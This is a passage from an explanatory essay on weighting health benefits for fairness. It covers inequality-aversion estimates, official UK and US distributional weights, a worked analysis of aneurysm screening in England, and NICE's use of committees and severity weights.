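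The labels given to groups also seem to matter. McNamara, Holmes and colleagues (2020), in *How averse are the UK general public to inequalities in health*, reviewed 15 studies, of which eight found aversion to inequality in lifetime health, two found none and five were mixed. A study that gave the groups neutral names estimated ε at between 5.8 and 7.6, while studies that described them by social class estimated it at 10.9 and 28.9. In the Dutch survey, the median was 5.36 with either kind of label, but everyone saw the neutral version first, so some people may have repeated their answers.

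Finally, some people refuse to trade. Reckers-Droog, van Exel and Brouwer (2018), in *Who should receive treatment?*, gave 261 Dutch adults four choices between treatments or groups of patients, and 24% declined to set priorities in any of them. Dropping these people from the analysis overstates willingness to trade, while counting them as strict egalitarians raises the estimate of ε.

### Weights in official guidance

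Governments that weight benefits have mostly relied instead on evidence about money. The Green Book is the UK Treasury's guide to appraising public spending. The 2022 edition lets analysts multiply a benefit by the ratio of median income to the recipient's income, raised to the power 1.3. A pound for a household on half the median income then counts as about £2.46, and a pound for one on twice the median as about 41p. Under the guidance, analysts who use these weights should also show the unweighted result.

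The White House budget office issues the equivalent US guide for regulations, Circular A-4. Its November 2023 revision allowed agencies to use weights of the same form with a power of 1.4, so a dollar for someone on half the median income would count as about $2.64. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the office to revoke that revision and reinstate the 2003 version, which calls for a description of who gains and who loses but supplies no weights.

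These official powers of 1.3 and 1.4 describe only the diminishing marginal utility of money, so anyone who also gives priority to people with low well-being would need a further weight. Comparing the powers with the estimates for health therefore doesn't show that officials care less about fairness than the public does.

In *Conducting Cost Benefit Analysis in Expected Utility Units Using Revealed Social Preferences*, Canning (2023) proposes inferring the weights from what governments already do. American agencies put the same value on every life, although people in the top quarter of incomes would pay about six times as much as those in the bottom quarter to avoid the same small risk of death. If avoiding that risk is equally valuable to both groups, a dollar must be worth about six times as much to the poorer group. By Harsanyi's theorem, a government with consistent preferences should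 apply the same weights in all its decisions.

This approach doesn't require a survey. But it assumes that agencies chose a single value of life because of a view about how much a dollar is worth to richer and poorer people, when they may only have wanted to avoid controversy over pricing poor people's lives lower. A modeller using this approach also has to avoid weighting twice. A single value of life already favours poorer people, compared with a value based on what they would pay themselves. Multiplying it by 2.64 as well would make saving a poorer person's life count for more than saving a richer person's, which may not be what anyone intended.

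### The price of fairness

A planner might also want to know how much a fair rule could cost before adopting it. Dimitris Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Nikolaos Trichakis worked this out in *The Price of Fairness* (2011). They define the price as the share of the largest possible total that the fair rule gives up:

$$\text{price}=\frac{\text{largest total}-\text{total under the fair rule}}{\text{largest total}}$$

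Suppose a clinic has £30,000 and nine patients, each of whom could gain up to 9 QALYs. Full treatment costs £10,000 each for three of them and £30,000 each for the other six, and a fraction of the money buys the same fraction of the benefit. The clinic achieves the largest total, 27 QALYs, by treating only the three patients whose treatment costs less.

The Nash formula, which maximises the product of the patients' gains, divides the money equally. Each of the three patients who are cheaper to treat then gains 3 QALYs and each of the others gains 1, for a total of 15. That is 12 QALYs, or 44%, below the maximum of 27. Maximin gives every patient the same gain, about 1.3 QALYs, for a total of 11.6, which is 57% below the maximum.

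Bertsimas and colleagues proved how bad this can get when n people could each gain the same maximum and the planner can blend the options freely. The price is never more than

$$1-\frac{2\sqrt n-1}{n}\ \text{ for the Nash formula, and }\ 1-\frac{4n}{(n+1)^2}\ \text{ for maximin.}$$

| People | Highest price, Nash formula | Highest price, maximin |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 11% |
| 9 | 44% | 64% |
| 100 | 81% | 96% |

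The clinic is a worst case for the Nash formula. In the worst case for maximin with nine patients, five are cheap, at £6,000 each, and a fair division produces 16.2 of a possible 45 QALYs. In a later paper (2012), the same researchers covered the formulas between Nash and maximin. With n people, the share of the possible total achieved in the worst case falls roughly in line with n^(−ε/(1+ε)) as n grows, so a higher ε leaves less.

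For a country of millions, these ceilings are close to 100%, so they hardly limit how much total benefit fairness could sacrifice. The loss depends mostly on how much the cost of helping varies from person to person. If all nine patients cost the same to treat, equal shares would not reduce the total benefit. In the screening example, choosing the cheaper cancer test for everyone saves 1,000 lives instead of 1,100, a loss of 9%. A planner should therefore calculate the loss for each case.

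The name is also a little loaded, because it implies that the largest total is the natural starting point and fairness is a deduction from it. The six patients who would get nothing under the plan with the largest total could reasonably ask why the other three patients' 27 QALYs should be the benchmark.

### Whether public opinion should set the weight

Every model used to allocate public money contains a value of ε, because leaving out the fairness term sets ε to zero. Few people choose zero when asked. Only 8% of respondents from the Netherlands in Robson and colleagues' analysis, and 1% of those from the United States in Shimamoto and colleagues', simply maximised total health. Since a value has to be chosen, one that the people who pay for the service would support seems better justified than one the modeller prefers.

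But a popular view can be wrong. Bunnik rejects the public's wish to hold patients' "own fault" against them. Anyone who agrees is judging public opinion by some other standard, so they can hardly treat it as the final authority on ε. A defender could answer that public opinion should decide only among morally acceptable values of ε. That is sensible, but it requires an argument about which values are acceptable, and a survey can't provide one.

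There may not be a public view to follow, either. The American median of 9.1 falls between the third of respondents who favoured the rich and the 41% who were strict egalitarians. Only 35 of the 440 gave the median answer. The best reason for using the median is that it would beat any other value in a majority vote, if everyone prefers values closer to their own. But the side that loses a vote may still have the better argument.

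Opinion also changes over time. In *How does exposure to COVID-19 influence health and income inequality aversion?*, a typical British respondent's aversion to health inequality rose from 0.36 in 2016 to 0.45 in 2020, on a scale from 0 to 1. People may have learned something about health inequality from the pandemic, in which case the later figure is better. The rise could also reflect a passing mood. Ubel's studies, in which the order of the questions changed the answers, suggest that much smaller things than a pandemic can affect what people say.

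Robson and colleagues left 629 of their 1,101 Dutch respondents out of the main analysis, mostly for good reasons such as contradictory answers. Older, poorer and less educated people were more likely to be excluded, which would be uncomfortable if the results were used to decide how much priority to give poor people's health. Reweighting the remaining answers by age, sex and education helps, but it can't recover the views of people who found the task confusing.

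Modellers can avoid some of these problems by using surveys only to check whether all the plausible estimates of ε lie on the same side of the value at which the decision changes. In the bowel screening example, the targeted letter was better when ε was above about 8. That letter is therefore better under the 2016 English estimate of 10.95, but sending the reminder to everyone is better under the newer estimate of 3.5. The surveys can't settle this choice, so someone has to defend one of the letters on its merits.

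## A full calculation: aneurysm screening in England

An abdominal aortic aneurysm is a permanent swelling of the body's main artery where it passes through the abdomen. It rarely causes symptoms before it bursts, and ruptures kill 3,000 to 4,000 people a year in England. The National Health Service (NHS) therefore invites men for one ultrasound scan in the year they turn 65. Clinics monitor moderately enlarged arteries and refer men with larger ones for possible surgery.

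Premji and colleagues examined whether this programme is still worthwhile if the distribution of health matters as well as the total. They used distributional cost-effectiveness analysis, which extends ordinary cost-effectiveness analysis by estimating which groups gain health from a programme and which lose it because the money can't be spent on other care. The modeller then scores the resulting distribution with a formula such as Atkinson's. Asaria and colleagues explain that the analysis must cover the whole population, not just the patients, because the NHS could have spent the same money on anyone.

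### From health gains to net effects

The researchers divided England into fifths by how deprived people's neighbourhoods are. They simulated a million men invited to screening in each fifth, and gave each man an identical twin who was not invited. The twins' arteries were identical and grew at the same rate, and both men would die of other causes on the same date, so any difference in their outcomes came from the invitation.

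In the most deprived fifth, an invitation adds 0.0052 QALYs per man on average, or about two days of full health, and costs the NHS £61.29. About 46,800 men in that fifth turn 65 each year, so inviting them all adds 244 QALYs and costs £2.9 million. Across all five groups, the programme produces 1,642 QALYs for £17.2 million, or about £10,500 per QALY.

To estimate the opportunity cost, Premji and colleagues assume that the NHS produces one extra QALY for every £13,000 it spends, so £17.2 million would have produced 1,325 QALYs elsewhere. They also assume that the most deprived fifth would have received about 26% of those QALYs, or 350, and the least deprived fifth 14%. The most deprived fifth therefore has a net loss of 106 QALYs (244 − 350 = −106).

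| Fifth of the population | Share of eligible men | QALYs gained | Cost | QALYs lost elsewhere | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most deprived | 17% | 244 | £2.9m | 350 | −106 |
| Second | 19% | 323 | £3.4m | 291 | +32 |
| Middle | 21% | 374 | £3.7m | 288 | +86 |
| Fourth | 22% | 331 | £3.7m | 212 | +120 |
| Least deprived | 22% | 370 | £3.6m | 185 | +185 |
| Total | 100% | 1,642 | £17.2m | 1,325 | +317 |

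(Some rows differ by one because of rounding. The published table labels its cost column as millions of pounds, but the figures are in pounds. Read literally, they would put the cost of the programme at £17 trillion.)

An ordinary cost-effectiveness analysis would report the total of +317 and recommend screening.

### Why the group with the greatest need loses

Aneurysms are about twice as common in the most deprived tenth of England as in the least deprived tenth, but three things limit how much poorer areas gain from screening. Fewer of their residents are men who have reached 65. Of those men, 67% attend the scan, compared with 83% in the least deprived fifth. Men from the most deprived areas who need planned surgery also wait longer for it, about 126 days compared with 104 in the middle fifth.

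To see how much of the loss comes from unequal access, the researchers assumed that every group had the best attendance, follow-up and waiting times found in any group. Under that assumption, the most deprived fifth lost 65 QALYs instead of 106. The scenario leaves out the cost of improving access.

The opportunity cost matters more. The most deprived fifth receives 15% of the programme's gains and bears 26% of its opportunity cost. When the researchers divided the opportunity cost equally among the five groups in another scenario, the loss fell to 21 QALYs. Premji and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to differences in the need for screening, but in their scenarios, the assumption about who bears the opportunity cost seems to explain more of it.

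Screening men in poor areas is still good value, at about £11,800 per QALY, which is less than £13,000. The −106 is the sum of two parts. Inviting men in the most deprived fifth displaces 221 QALYs of other care. That fifth loses 58 of those QALYs but still has a net gain of 186 from the screening. Inviting men in the other four fifths takes another 292 QALYs from the most deprived fifth and brings it no benefit. Leaving poor areas out of the programme would therefore nearly triple their loss, from 106 to 292 QALYs.

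### How the verdict depends on ε

The programme has been running for years, so current figures for lifetime health already include its effects. Premji and colleagues subtract its net effects from these figures to estimate what health would be without screening. They then use Atkinson's formula to calculate the equally distributed equivalent with and without the programme. Screening is better if it raises this figure.

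The changes are minute. Spread over the roughly 11 million people in the most deprived fifth, a loss of 106 QALYs is about five minutes of full health each. The gap in lifetime health between the most and least deprived fifths is about 12 years. For changes this small, comparing the two equivalents amounts to checking whether the following sum is positive:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{5}\frac{\text{net effect on group } i}{h_i^{\,\varepsilon}}$$

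where h is a group's lifetime health. Love-Koh, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposition of Quality-Adjusted Life Expectancy Inequalities*, cite earlier estimates of 63.2 QALYs at birth for the most deprived fifth and 75.1 for the least. If the other groups are evenly spaced between them, we get the results below. The last two columns measure everything in QALYs for the most deprived fifth.

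| ε | Value of a QALY in the least deprived fifth, against 1 in the most deprived | Combined gains of the other four fifths | Loss of the most deprived fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 423 | 106 |
| 3.5 | 0.55 | 267 | 106 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 120 | 106 |
| 15 | 0.08 | 69 | 106 |

On these rounded figures, the two policies are equally good when ε is about 11. Premji and colleagues put this value at 10. At either value, screening is the worse policy only if a QALY lost in the most deprived fifth counts more than about four times as much as the average QALY gained by everyone else.

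The main analysis uses the slider experiment's estimate of 3.5, at which screening is clearly better than no screening. But the older English survey's median of 10.95 is above the value at which the two options tie, so a modeller who preferred that survey would recommend ending the programme. If everyone had the best access, the tie would rise to about 15. With equal opportunity costs, screening is better at every value tested, up to 20.

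The paper's label for this approach, "Rawlsian prioritarian", is misleading because economists associate Rawls with maximin. The most deprived fifth loses in the main analysis and in both scenarios, so maximin would rule out screening each time. An ε of 3.5 lets gains to better-off people outweigh that loss.

### Who bears the opportunity cost

The 26% and 14% shares come from Love-Koh, Cookson and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Social Variation in the Health Effects of Changes in Health Care*. Nobody can observe which patients go without when the NHS pays for a scan, so the researchers estimated the shares indirectly. They took an earlier estimate of how much health extra spending produces in each area of disease, in which respiratory disease accounted for 30% of the total and cancer for only 3%. They then divided the health in each area according to who uses hospitals for those diseases,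 based on 19 million episodes of care. People from deprived areas use more hospital care for almost everything except cancer, so they were assigned the largest share.

This assumes that an episode of care does equal good whoever receives it. Richer patients may recover better because they have fewer other illnesses and more time and money for getting well, in which case 26% is too high. Poorer patients may also seek help only when they are sicker and have more to gain, which would make the figure too low. The method also assumes that the people who use hospitals now are the ones who would benefit from extra spending.

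In *Do the Poor Gain More?*, Anaya-Montes, Grašič and colleagues (2025) tested the result more directly. For historical reasons, some parts of England get more hospital funding than the official formula says they need, and others get less. They used these differences to estimate how extra money affected death rates in 32,784 neighbourhoods in 2018. The middle fifth by deprivation gained most, and they found no reliable difference between the two more deprived fifths and the two less deprived ones. They conclude that the evidence supports an equal split of opportunity costs.

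If they are right, the scenario with a loss of 21 QALYs is a better guide than the main result. The most deprived fifth would even gain from screening if it bore less than about 18% of the opportunity cost, which is possible if the middle fifth bears more than its share. But the study measured only deaths. Love-Koh and colleagues found one of the steepest gradients in favour of deprived areas in mental health, where extra spending may do most of its good without preventing deaths.

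The figure of £13,000 per QALY matters just as much. Asaria and colleagues used £20,000 in their study of bowel screening. Using that figure here would cut the total opportunity cost to 861 QALYs, and the most deprived fifth would gain about 17 QALYs instead of losing 106. No group would then lose, and screening would be preferred at any ε, even under maximin. If the true figure were below about £10,500, the programme would reduce total health.

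The £13,000 figure may be too high or too low. Love-Koh and colleagues report that researchers checked the assumptions behind it with clinical experts, and the results suggested it was too high. But it is based on spending in 2008–09, while the programme's costs are in 2020–21 prices, so it may be too low for this calculation.

### The baseline, the groups and the missing error bars

Premji and colleagues measure how badly off each group is by the lifetime health its members can expect at birth. They acknowledge that this makes programmes for older people more likely to look unequal, because fewer people in deprived areas live long enough to use them.

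We could instead use the health people can still expect at 65 as the baseline. In Love-Koh, Schneider and colleagues' newer figures, the least deprived fifth can expect 18% more health than the most deprived at birth, but 43% more at 65. If we changed only the baseline and again spaced the groups evenly, the ε at which the tie occurs would fall from 10 to about 5. Lifetime health still seems the better baseline here, because the patients who lose other care may be any age.

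Averages for five groups also hide large differences between the people in each group. The average loss of five minutes of health comes from a few patients, whom nobody can identify, who die earlier or live in worse health because the money went to screening. The benefit goes to the few men who avoid a fatal rupture. These men have also outlived any neighbours who died in their forties or fifties, yet the formula gives everyone in the same fifth the same priority.

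The largest transfer may be from women to men, which the table doesn't show. The programme invites only men, because earlier research put the cost of screening women at about £31,000 per QALY. Yet women bear about 54% of opportunity costs, according to Love-Koh and colleagues' 2020 estimates. On those estimates, women would lose about 715 QALYs and men would gain about 1,030. Love-Koh and colleagues warn against relying on their split between the sexes, since it mostly reflects how much care women use. Even so, comparing men with women would show a much bigger conflict than comparing rich with poor.

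The study also lacks a probabilistic uncertainty analysis, in which researchers rerun a model many times with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges. Asaria and colleagues did this 1,000 times for bowel screening. Without such an analysis, we can't tell how likely it is that the most deprived fifth really loses, or how far the tie might be from 10.

From the most to the least deprived fifth, the gains per man are 0.0052, 0.0062, 0.0064, 0.0054 and 0.0061 QALYs. These figures call for some caution, because it isn't obvious why the fourth group should gain so much less than the groups on either side, and some of the difference may be noise. The most deprived fifth would need to gain about 0.0075 per man to break even, so a small error in its figure wouldn't turn the loss into a gain. But it could easily move the tie past 10.95, which would change the answer for anyone who relies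 on the older survey.

### How screening compares with other treatments

*Aggregate Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Health Technologies* (Love-Koh, Cookson and colleagues, 2019) applies a simpler version of the method to 27 treatments recommended between 2012 and 2014 by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on what to fund. It divides the manufacturers' estimates of total benefit between groups according to their use of hospitals for the disease, instead of simulating each group.

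| Effect on total health | Effect on inequality | Number of treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Increases it | Reduces it | 14 |
| Increases it | Increases it | 5 |
| Reduces it | Increases it | 8 |

Most of these treatments therefore required no trade-off between total health and equality. Eight made both worse, because they displaced more health than they produced and the losses fell most heavily on deprived areas. Only five involved the same trade-off as aneurysm screening, and all five still had a net benefit at an ε of 10.95. The largest was apixaban, a drug for an irregular heartbeat. It added about 62,700 QALYs, and the increase in inequality reduced its value by only 8%.

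Aneurysm screening does worse on equality partly because of who receives the benefit. On average, the most deprived fifth got 23% of the health gains from the 27 treatments and the least deprived fifth got 16%. For screening, the shares were 15% and 23%. Treatments go to people who are already ill, who more often live in poor areas, whereas screening helps people who reach 65 and attend a scan.

The simpler method also makes treatments look better than they are. It assumes that every eligible patient gets the treatment and benefits equally, so it would have missed the differences in attendance and waiting times that Premji and colleagues found. Manufacturers' estimates of the cost per QALY were about £6,200 lower on average than those of independent reviewers. When Love-Koh and colleagues corrected for this by lowering the benefits, the number of treatments that improved both total health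 and equality fell from 14 to ten. When they raised the costs instead, it fell to six.

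## Limits, lotteries and committee judgement in place of a weight

The verdict on aneurysm screening depended on which survey the value of ε came from. A health service that distrusts all such surveys could leave fairness out of the utility function and instead protect it by maximising total benefit within a limit, drawing lots, or letting a committee depart from the model's answer. None of these methods requires anyone to state a weight, although a weight is often implicit in the result.

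### A floor under people's chances

In the colon cancer example, the government could maximise lives saved while requiring that everyone have at least a 0.001 chance of being saved, which is the chance the cheaper test offers. This would rule out giving the better test to a fixed half of the population, because the other half would have no chance. The government could still choose the half by lottery, which would give everyone a chance of 0.0011.

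This condition is easy to state and check, but it applies no matter how much benefit is lost. Even if the better test saved 5,000 people in a fixed half instead of 1,100, the government could not use it. A similar rule that no fifth of the population may lose health would have ended aneurysm screening over an average loss of five minutes per person.

### Absolute bans under risk

Some people hold that certain limits, such as a ban on killing the innocent, apply no matter how much good breaking them would do. Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* models such a ban by giving every breach a utility of minus infinity. Nearly every option carries some chance of a breach, as sending out the ambulance did, so nearly all of them would have an expected utility of minus infinity and the model could not rank them.

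The modeller could instead score breaches separately and look at benefits only to break ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out that such a model would minimise the chance of a breach no matter how much benefit was lost. Huemer's *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010) also considers banning an option only when it is certain to cause a breach. But almost nothing is certain, so the ban would almost never apply.

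The remaining option is a threshold, such as forbidding any act with more than a 10% chance of a breach. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith object with a case about two skiers. Each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a marksman can stop each skier only by shooting them. The marksman may kill a deliberate attacker, but must never kill someone who is unaware of the danger.

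Suppose each skier has an independent 8% chance of being unaware. This is below the threshold, so the marksman may shoot either one. But the chance that at least one of them is unaware is 1 − 0.92² = 15.4%, so the risk of shooting both is over the threshold. If we judge each shot separately, the marksman may kill both skiers with two bullets, but not with a single bullet that hits them both.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch reply that the threshold should apply to the risk each person faces, which permits both shots however many bullets they take. Huemer answers that this would favour spreading risks over many people. With a limit of 1%, a planner could expose 1,000 people to a 0.9% risk of death each, which would kill about nine of them, but could not expose one person to a risk of 1.1%.

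Any particular threshold also looks arbitrary. Tarsney tries to derive one from a principle that hardly anyone rejects, which is never to choose an option if another is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. Suppose you may have promised to help a friend paint a house, but would rather watch a game. Suppose also that keeping a promise is infinitely good and breaking one is infinitely bad. If you made no promise, the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5. If the chance that you promised is at least 50%, painting is at least as likely as the game to be worth at least 5, at least 20 or infinitely much, so you should paint. Below 50%, the game is more likely to be worth at least 20, so the principle does not determine which to choose.

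The principle produces a threshold without anyone choosing it, which is impressive. But 50% is far too high for most public decisions, since the principle alone would not rule out a 40% risk of killing someone.

An ordinary utility function can do better if it caps the value of benefits. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, saving lives can never add more than 100, while killing an innocent person subtracts 1,000. No number of lives saved can then justify a certain killing, but a large enough number can justify a small risk of one. Suppose saving n people scores 100n/(n + 10). A 5% risk of killing someone subtracts 50, so the risk is worth taking to save more than ten people. The drawback is that saving 990 people scores 99 and saving 9,990 scores 99.9, so saving the other 9,000 adds almost nothing.

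Public bodies face a further problem because they repeat the same risk often. If an operation has a 0.05% risk of death, a hospital that performs it 10,000 times has a 99% chance of killing at least one patient. A limit on the hospital's total risk would therefore ban an operation that each patient might sensibly accept. Sven Ove Hansson suggests that a risk is acceptable only if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Surgery usually passes this test, because the patients who run the risk also stand to gain.

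### Pooled organ lists

A limit can have a practical purpose when the people it protects are free to leave. *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation* (Okada, 2026) models regions that could merge their organ waiting lists. Patients and organs arrive at random, patients die or drop out while waiting, and an organ goes to waste if it suits nobody on the list. A merged list wastes fewer organs because a suitable patient may be waiting in another region.

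In one of Okada's examples, region 1 supplies ten organs in the time region 2 supplies two. In that time, region 1 adds ten patients who would gain 2 units from a transplant and ten who would gain 1. Region 2 adds fifty patients who would gain 2 and ten who would gain 1. Separate lists use about 8.6 of the twelve organs, and a merged list uses 11.9. The middle column below follows from Okada's formulas if region 1 wins every tie between patients who would gain the same amount.

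| | Separate lists | Merged, greatest total benefit | Merged, no region worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average benefit per patient, region 1 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Average benefit per patient, region 2 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Total benefit | 14.6 | 23.6 | 22.1 |

The utilitarian rule gives each organ to whoever would gain most. Region 1's lower-benefit patients therefore wait behind region 2's higher-benefit ones, and their chance of a transplant falls from 26% to under 2%. Region 1 would be better off on its own, so it has a reason to leave. Requiring that no region end up worse off lowers the total benefit by 6% but keeps more than four fifths of the gain from merging.

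This limit works like a weight. Okada shows that the best list under it counts every benefit in region 1 double. Lower-benefit patients in region 1 then tie with higher-benefit patients in region 2, and a lottery at registration can order them by placing about 46% of the former ahead of the latter. The double weight follows from the limit and the supply of organs and patients, not from anyone's choice, so it would change whenever the limit or the supply did.

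The fairness of the result is doubtful. A higher-benefit patient has a 45% chance of a transplant in region 1 and an 11% chance in region 2. The limit preserves region 1's initial advantage because region 1 can threaten to leave, but that threat doesn't give its patients a stronger claim to a transplant. The best defence is that patients in region 2 gain too, since their chance would be only 4% if the regions separated.

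The limit also protects only the average. The chance of a transplant for lower-benefit patients in Region 1 still falls from 26% to 17%. A separate floor for each type of patient in each region would prevent that, but would reduce the total benefit by another 4.4%.

Okada also applies the model roughly to American kidney data from 2023. A single list that gave every patient the same chance would produce 2.6% more transplants than eleven separate regional lists, but would leave four regions worse off. Every transplant counts equally in this version of the model, so Okada could satisfy all eleven regions without losing any of the extra transplants.

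### Weighted lotteries

Segal (2004), in *Fair Bias*, describes two patients who both need the only dose of a medicine. The dose would give the first patient a 50% chance of survival and the second a 25% chance. Suppose each will die without it. The table shows what would happen if a hospital faced 1,200 such pairs.

| Rule | First patient's chance of the medicine | Survival chances | Survivors | Lives lost against the first rule |
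|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always treat the first patient | 1 | 50% and 0% | 600 | 0 |
| Lottery weighted by survival chances | 2/3 | 33% and 8% | 500 | 100 |
| Equal lottery | 1/2 | 25% and 12.5% | 450 | 150 |
| Lottery that equalises survival | 1/3 | 17% and 17% | 400 | 200 |

Segal proves that the weighted lottery is the one a planner would choose to maximise the sum of the square roots of the patients' survival chances. That is Atkinson's formula with ε = 0.5, applied ex ante. More generally, if the medicine gives the patients survival chances of s₁ and s₂, and p is the first patient's chance of getting it, the best lottery satisfies

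$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\left(\frac{s_1}{s_2}\right)^{\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}}$$

The equal lottery corresponds to ε = 1, and the lottery that equalises survival is the limit as ε grows without bound. A hospital that adopts any of these lotteries therefore acts as if it had chosen an ε.

Segal's main argument for weighted lotteries is that exact ties are rare, so a hospital that draws lots only for ties will hardly ever draw them. If it also tosses a coin when the difference between patients is small, at some point a tiny further difference cuts the chance of the patient with the weaker claim from 50% to zero. In a weighted lottery, that chance falls gradually. Kamm is sympathetic to part of this argument and suggests in *Cost Effectiveness Analysis and Fairness* that it may be wrong to take away someone's 50% chance merely because treating another patient would have a slightly better outcome.

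Broome's theory also supports giving weaker claims some chance, but whether it supports these odds is less clear. Both patients will die without the medicine, so they seem to need it equally. If need determines the strength of a claim, they should have equal chances. Weighting the lottery by prognosis favours the first patient twice, because they are twice as likely to get the medicine and twice as likely to benefit from it. Their chance of survival is therefore four times the second patient's. Segal accepts this, attributing half of the advantage to the lottery and half to nature.

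The case against any lottery here is that at least 100 more people would die. If people did not know which patient they would be, each would have a 25% chance of survival under the first rule and a 21% chance under the weighted lottery. That seems to give people who could agree to a rule before falling ill a strong reason to prefer the first one. The reason is weaker for someone who has always had the condition that makes the medicine less effective.

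Weighted lotteries between groups can sacrifice far more expected value. Kamm discusses giving each group a chance in proportion to its size, while Broome would save the larger group. Segal imagines one island with 1,000 people, 1,000 islands with one person each, and a boat that can visit only one island. With proportional chances, the boat would go to the crowded island half the time and otherwise save just one person. Under the square-root formula, it would go to the crowded island with probability 1,000/1,001, which is much easier to accept.

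A hospital also has to decide who enters the draw. Huesch (*One and done*, 2012) points out that drawing lots does not make people's claims equal. If two patients have the same medical need, Huesch would give a kidney to the one who has never had a transplant ahead of the one who needs a second. The Council on Ethical and Judicial Affairs, an American medical ethics body, regards past treatment as irrelevant to present need. Among Italian medical students, 76% approved of a second transplant for a child when nobody else needed the kidney, but 32% did when ten patients were competing for it.

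### NICE's committees

NICE leaves the trade-off between total health and equality to its committees. Since May 2025, its guidance has set out how drug companies can submit distributional cost-effectiveness analyses, the method used in the aneurysm study, alongside their usual evidence. Under NICE's *Support document* (2025), companies should report the gains and losses for each fifth of the population, ranked by deprivation. They should not weight QALYs by social group or use formulas with an inequality aversion parameter.

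The committee may then accept a higher cost per QALY for a treatment that substantially reduces inequality, or insist on a lower one for a treatment that substantially increases it. The normal range has been £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY since April 2026, when NICE implemented a government decision to raise it (NICE, 2026).

Even without weights, the guidance affects how unequal a treatment looks. NICE recommends that companies start by assuming that each fifth of the population bears 20% of the opportunity cost. The steepest alternative it recommends assigns 24% to the most deprived fifth and 16% to the least. The main aneurysm analysis used 26% and 14%, a steeper split than in any of NICE's standard scenarios.

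NICE's *Health inequalities modular update consultation* (2025) explains why the institute refuses to use weights. How much an inequality matters depends on its size, its causes, the groups involved and the quality of the evidence, and these vary from case to case. The results of public attitude surveys also vary widely, and NICE doubts that further research will produce a definitive set of weights.

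One respondent to the consultation replied that moving the threshold is itself a form of weighting. A committee that accepts £42,000 per QALY where it would normally stop at £35,000 is counting each QALY as 1.2. NICE answers that this is not a fixed weight, because the committee's judgement depends on the circumstances. That is true, but the committee is still weighting QALYs when it moves the threshold.

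Others proposed temporary weights while research continued, as NICE had done with the values for a quality-of-life questionnaire. NICE responded that every appraisal needs quality-of-life values, whereas the analysis of inequality is optional and works without weights. This is a fair reason not to impose a single ε. However, the guidance also seems to rule out calculating the ε at which a decision would change, even though that calculation commits nobody to a weight. For aneurysm screening, a committee could learn that the most deprived fifth loses health, but not that this loss must count about four times as much as other people's gains to reverse the verdict.

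NICE's *Monitoring and implementation of the health inequalities modular update* (2026), a paper for its July board meeting, found only two appraisals in which a company had submitted such an analysis and a committee had published its view. One concerned pembrolizumab for cervical cancer, which is more common in deprived areas. The committee criticised the analysis for covering too broad a group of patients and not testing its assumptions, but accepted that the drug could reduce inequality and that this could affect the threshold. The paper gives no figure for the effect. The other concerned zanidatamab for biliary tract cancer. The committee found only a small difference between rich and poor areas and judged the effect on inequality negligible.

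NICE says that having two cases is in line with what it expected, because it designed the update for exceptional circumstances and companies need time to prepare the data. Two cases are too few to show whether committees judge consistently. In the second, the committee also took into account how many patients were eligible, which is puzzling. A drug for fewer patients has a smaller effect on inequality, but it also produces fewer QALYs, so the number of patients should make no difference to how much the NHS pays per QALY.

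### Severity weights

NICE does use fixed weights for severe illness, multiplying QALYs by 1.2 or 1.7 according to how much future health patients lose under existing treatment (Gentilini, Hawksworth and colleagues, *From Health Technology Assessment to Clinical Guidelines*). Patients who lose 85% to 95% of their expected QALYs, or 12 to 18 QALYs, qualify for the lower weight, and those who lose more qualify for the higher one (Office of Health Economics, *Understanding societal preferences for priority by disease severity in England & Wales*). A 30-year-old who loses 13 of 22 expected QALYs qualifies for the lower weight by the number lost, and an 80-year-old who loses 4.5 of 5 qualifies by the share.

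These weights can determine whether patients get a treatment. A drug that costs £40,000 per QALY is above the normal range. A weight of 1.2 brings the weighted cost down to about £33,300 per QALY, and a weight of 1.7 brings it down to about £23,500.

The weights are not based on a settled view of what the public wants, either. NICE introduced them in January 2022 to replace an extra weight for treatments at the end of life, and Wailoo, Bell Gorrod and colleagues report that it intended the change to be cost-neutral. NICE has since helped to commission a larger survey that could inform the weights, according to its *Questions from the public* (2026).

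NICE applies severity weights while the evidence is still incomplete, but cites incomplete evidence as a reason not to apply inequality weights. Severity weights are easier to apply because an ordinary appraisal already estimates how much health patients lose, whereas an analysis of inequality also needs data on patients' social background and on who loses other care. Severity weights may also be less controversial because they depend on a patient's illness rather than their social group. Neither difference shows that 1.2 and 1.7 are the right weights.

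Fixed weights still leave room for judgement. *Frequency and Acceptability of Severity Modifier in NICE Technology Appraisals* (2026) found that committees accepted a severity weight for at least one comparison in 39 of 41 appraisals. Companies asked for a weight of 1.7 in 18 of them. Committees fully accepted ten of those requests, allowed only 1.2 in six, and accepted 1.7 in narrower circumstances in two. In one appraisal, the committee allowed 1.2 although the treatment did not meet the formal criteria.

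### What a patient can challenge

Someone who misses out on treatment can hold a health service to a published limit more easily than to a committee's sense of what is substantial. The limit applies to everyone in the same way, and anyone with the figures can check whether the service kept to it. Its drawback is harder to see, because Okada's regions would agree to a simple promise that nobody loses and would learn only from a calculation that benefits in one region now count double.

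A lottery protects well against favouritism because no official chooses the loser. The hospital can publish the odds and let outsiders watch the draw. But it must still defend the odds, and if it gives one patient twice the chance of another, they could fairly object to it describing the result as pure luck. Lotteries are also better suited to allocating single organs or doses than to deciding which drugs to fund for a whole country.

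Committees are the most flexible. They can notice, for example, that a trial recruited hardly anyone from deprived areas, and allow for the missing evidence. They can also explain their reasons in words patients understand. Their weakness is consistency, since nobody can tell from words like "substantial" whether two committees would treat the same inequality alike. Without adopting a fixed weight, NICE could reduce this problem by publishing the threshold each committee would have used with and without counting the effect on inequality. The ratio of the two would be the weight the committee had applied, and patients and companies could compare it across appraisals.

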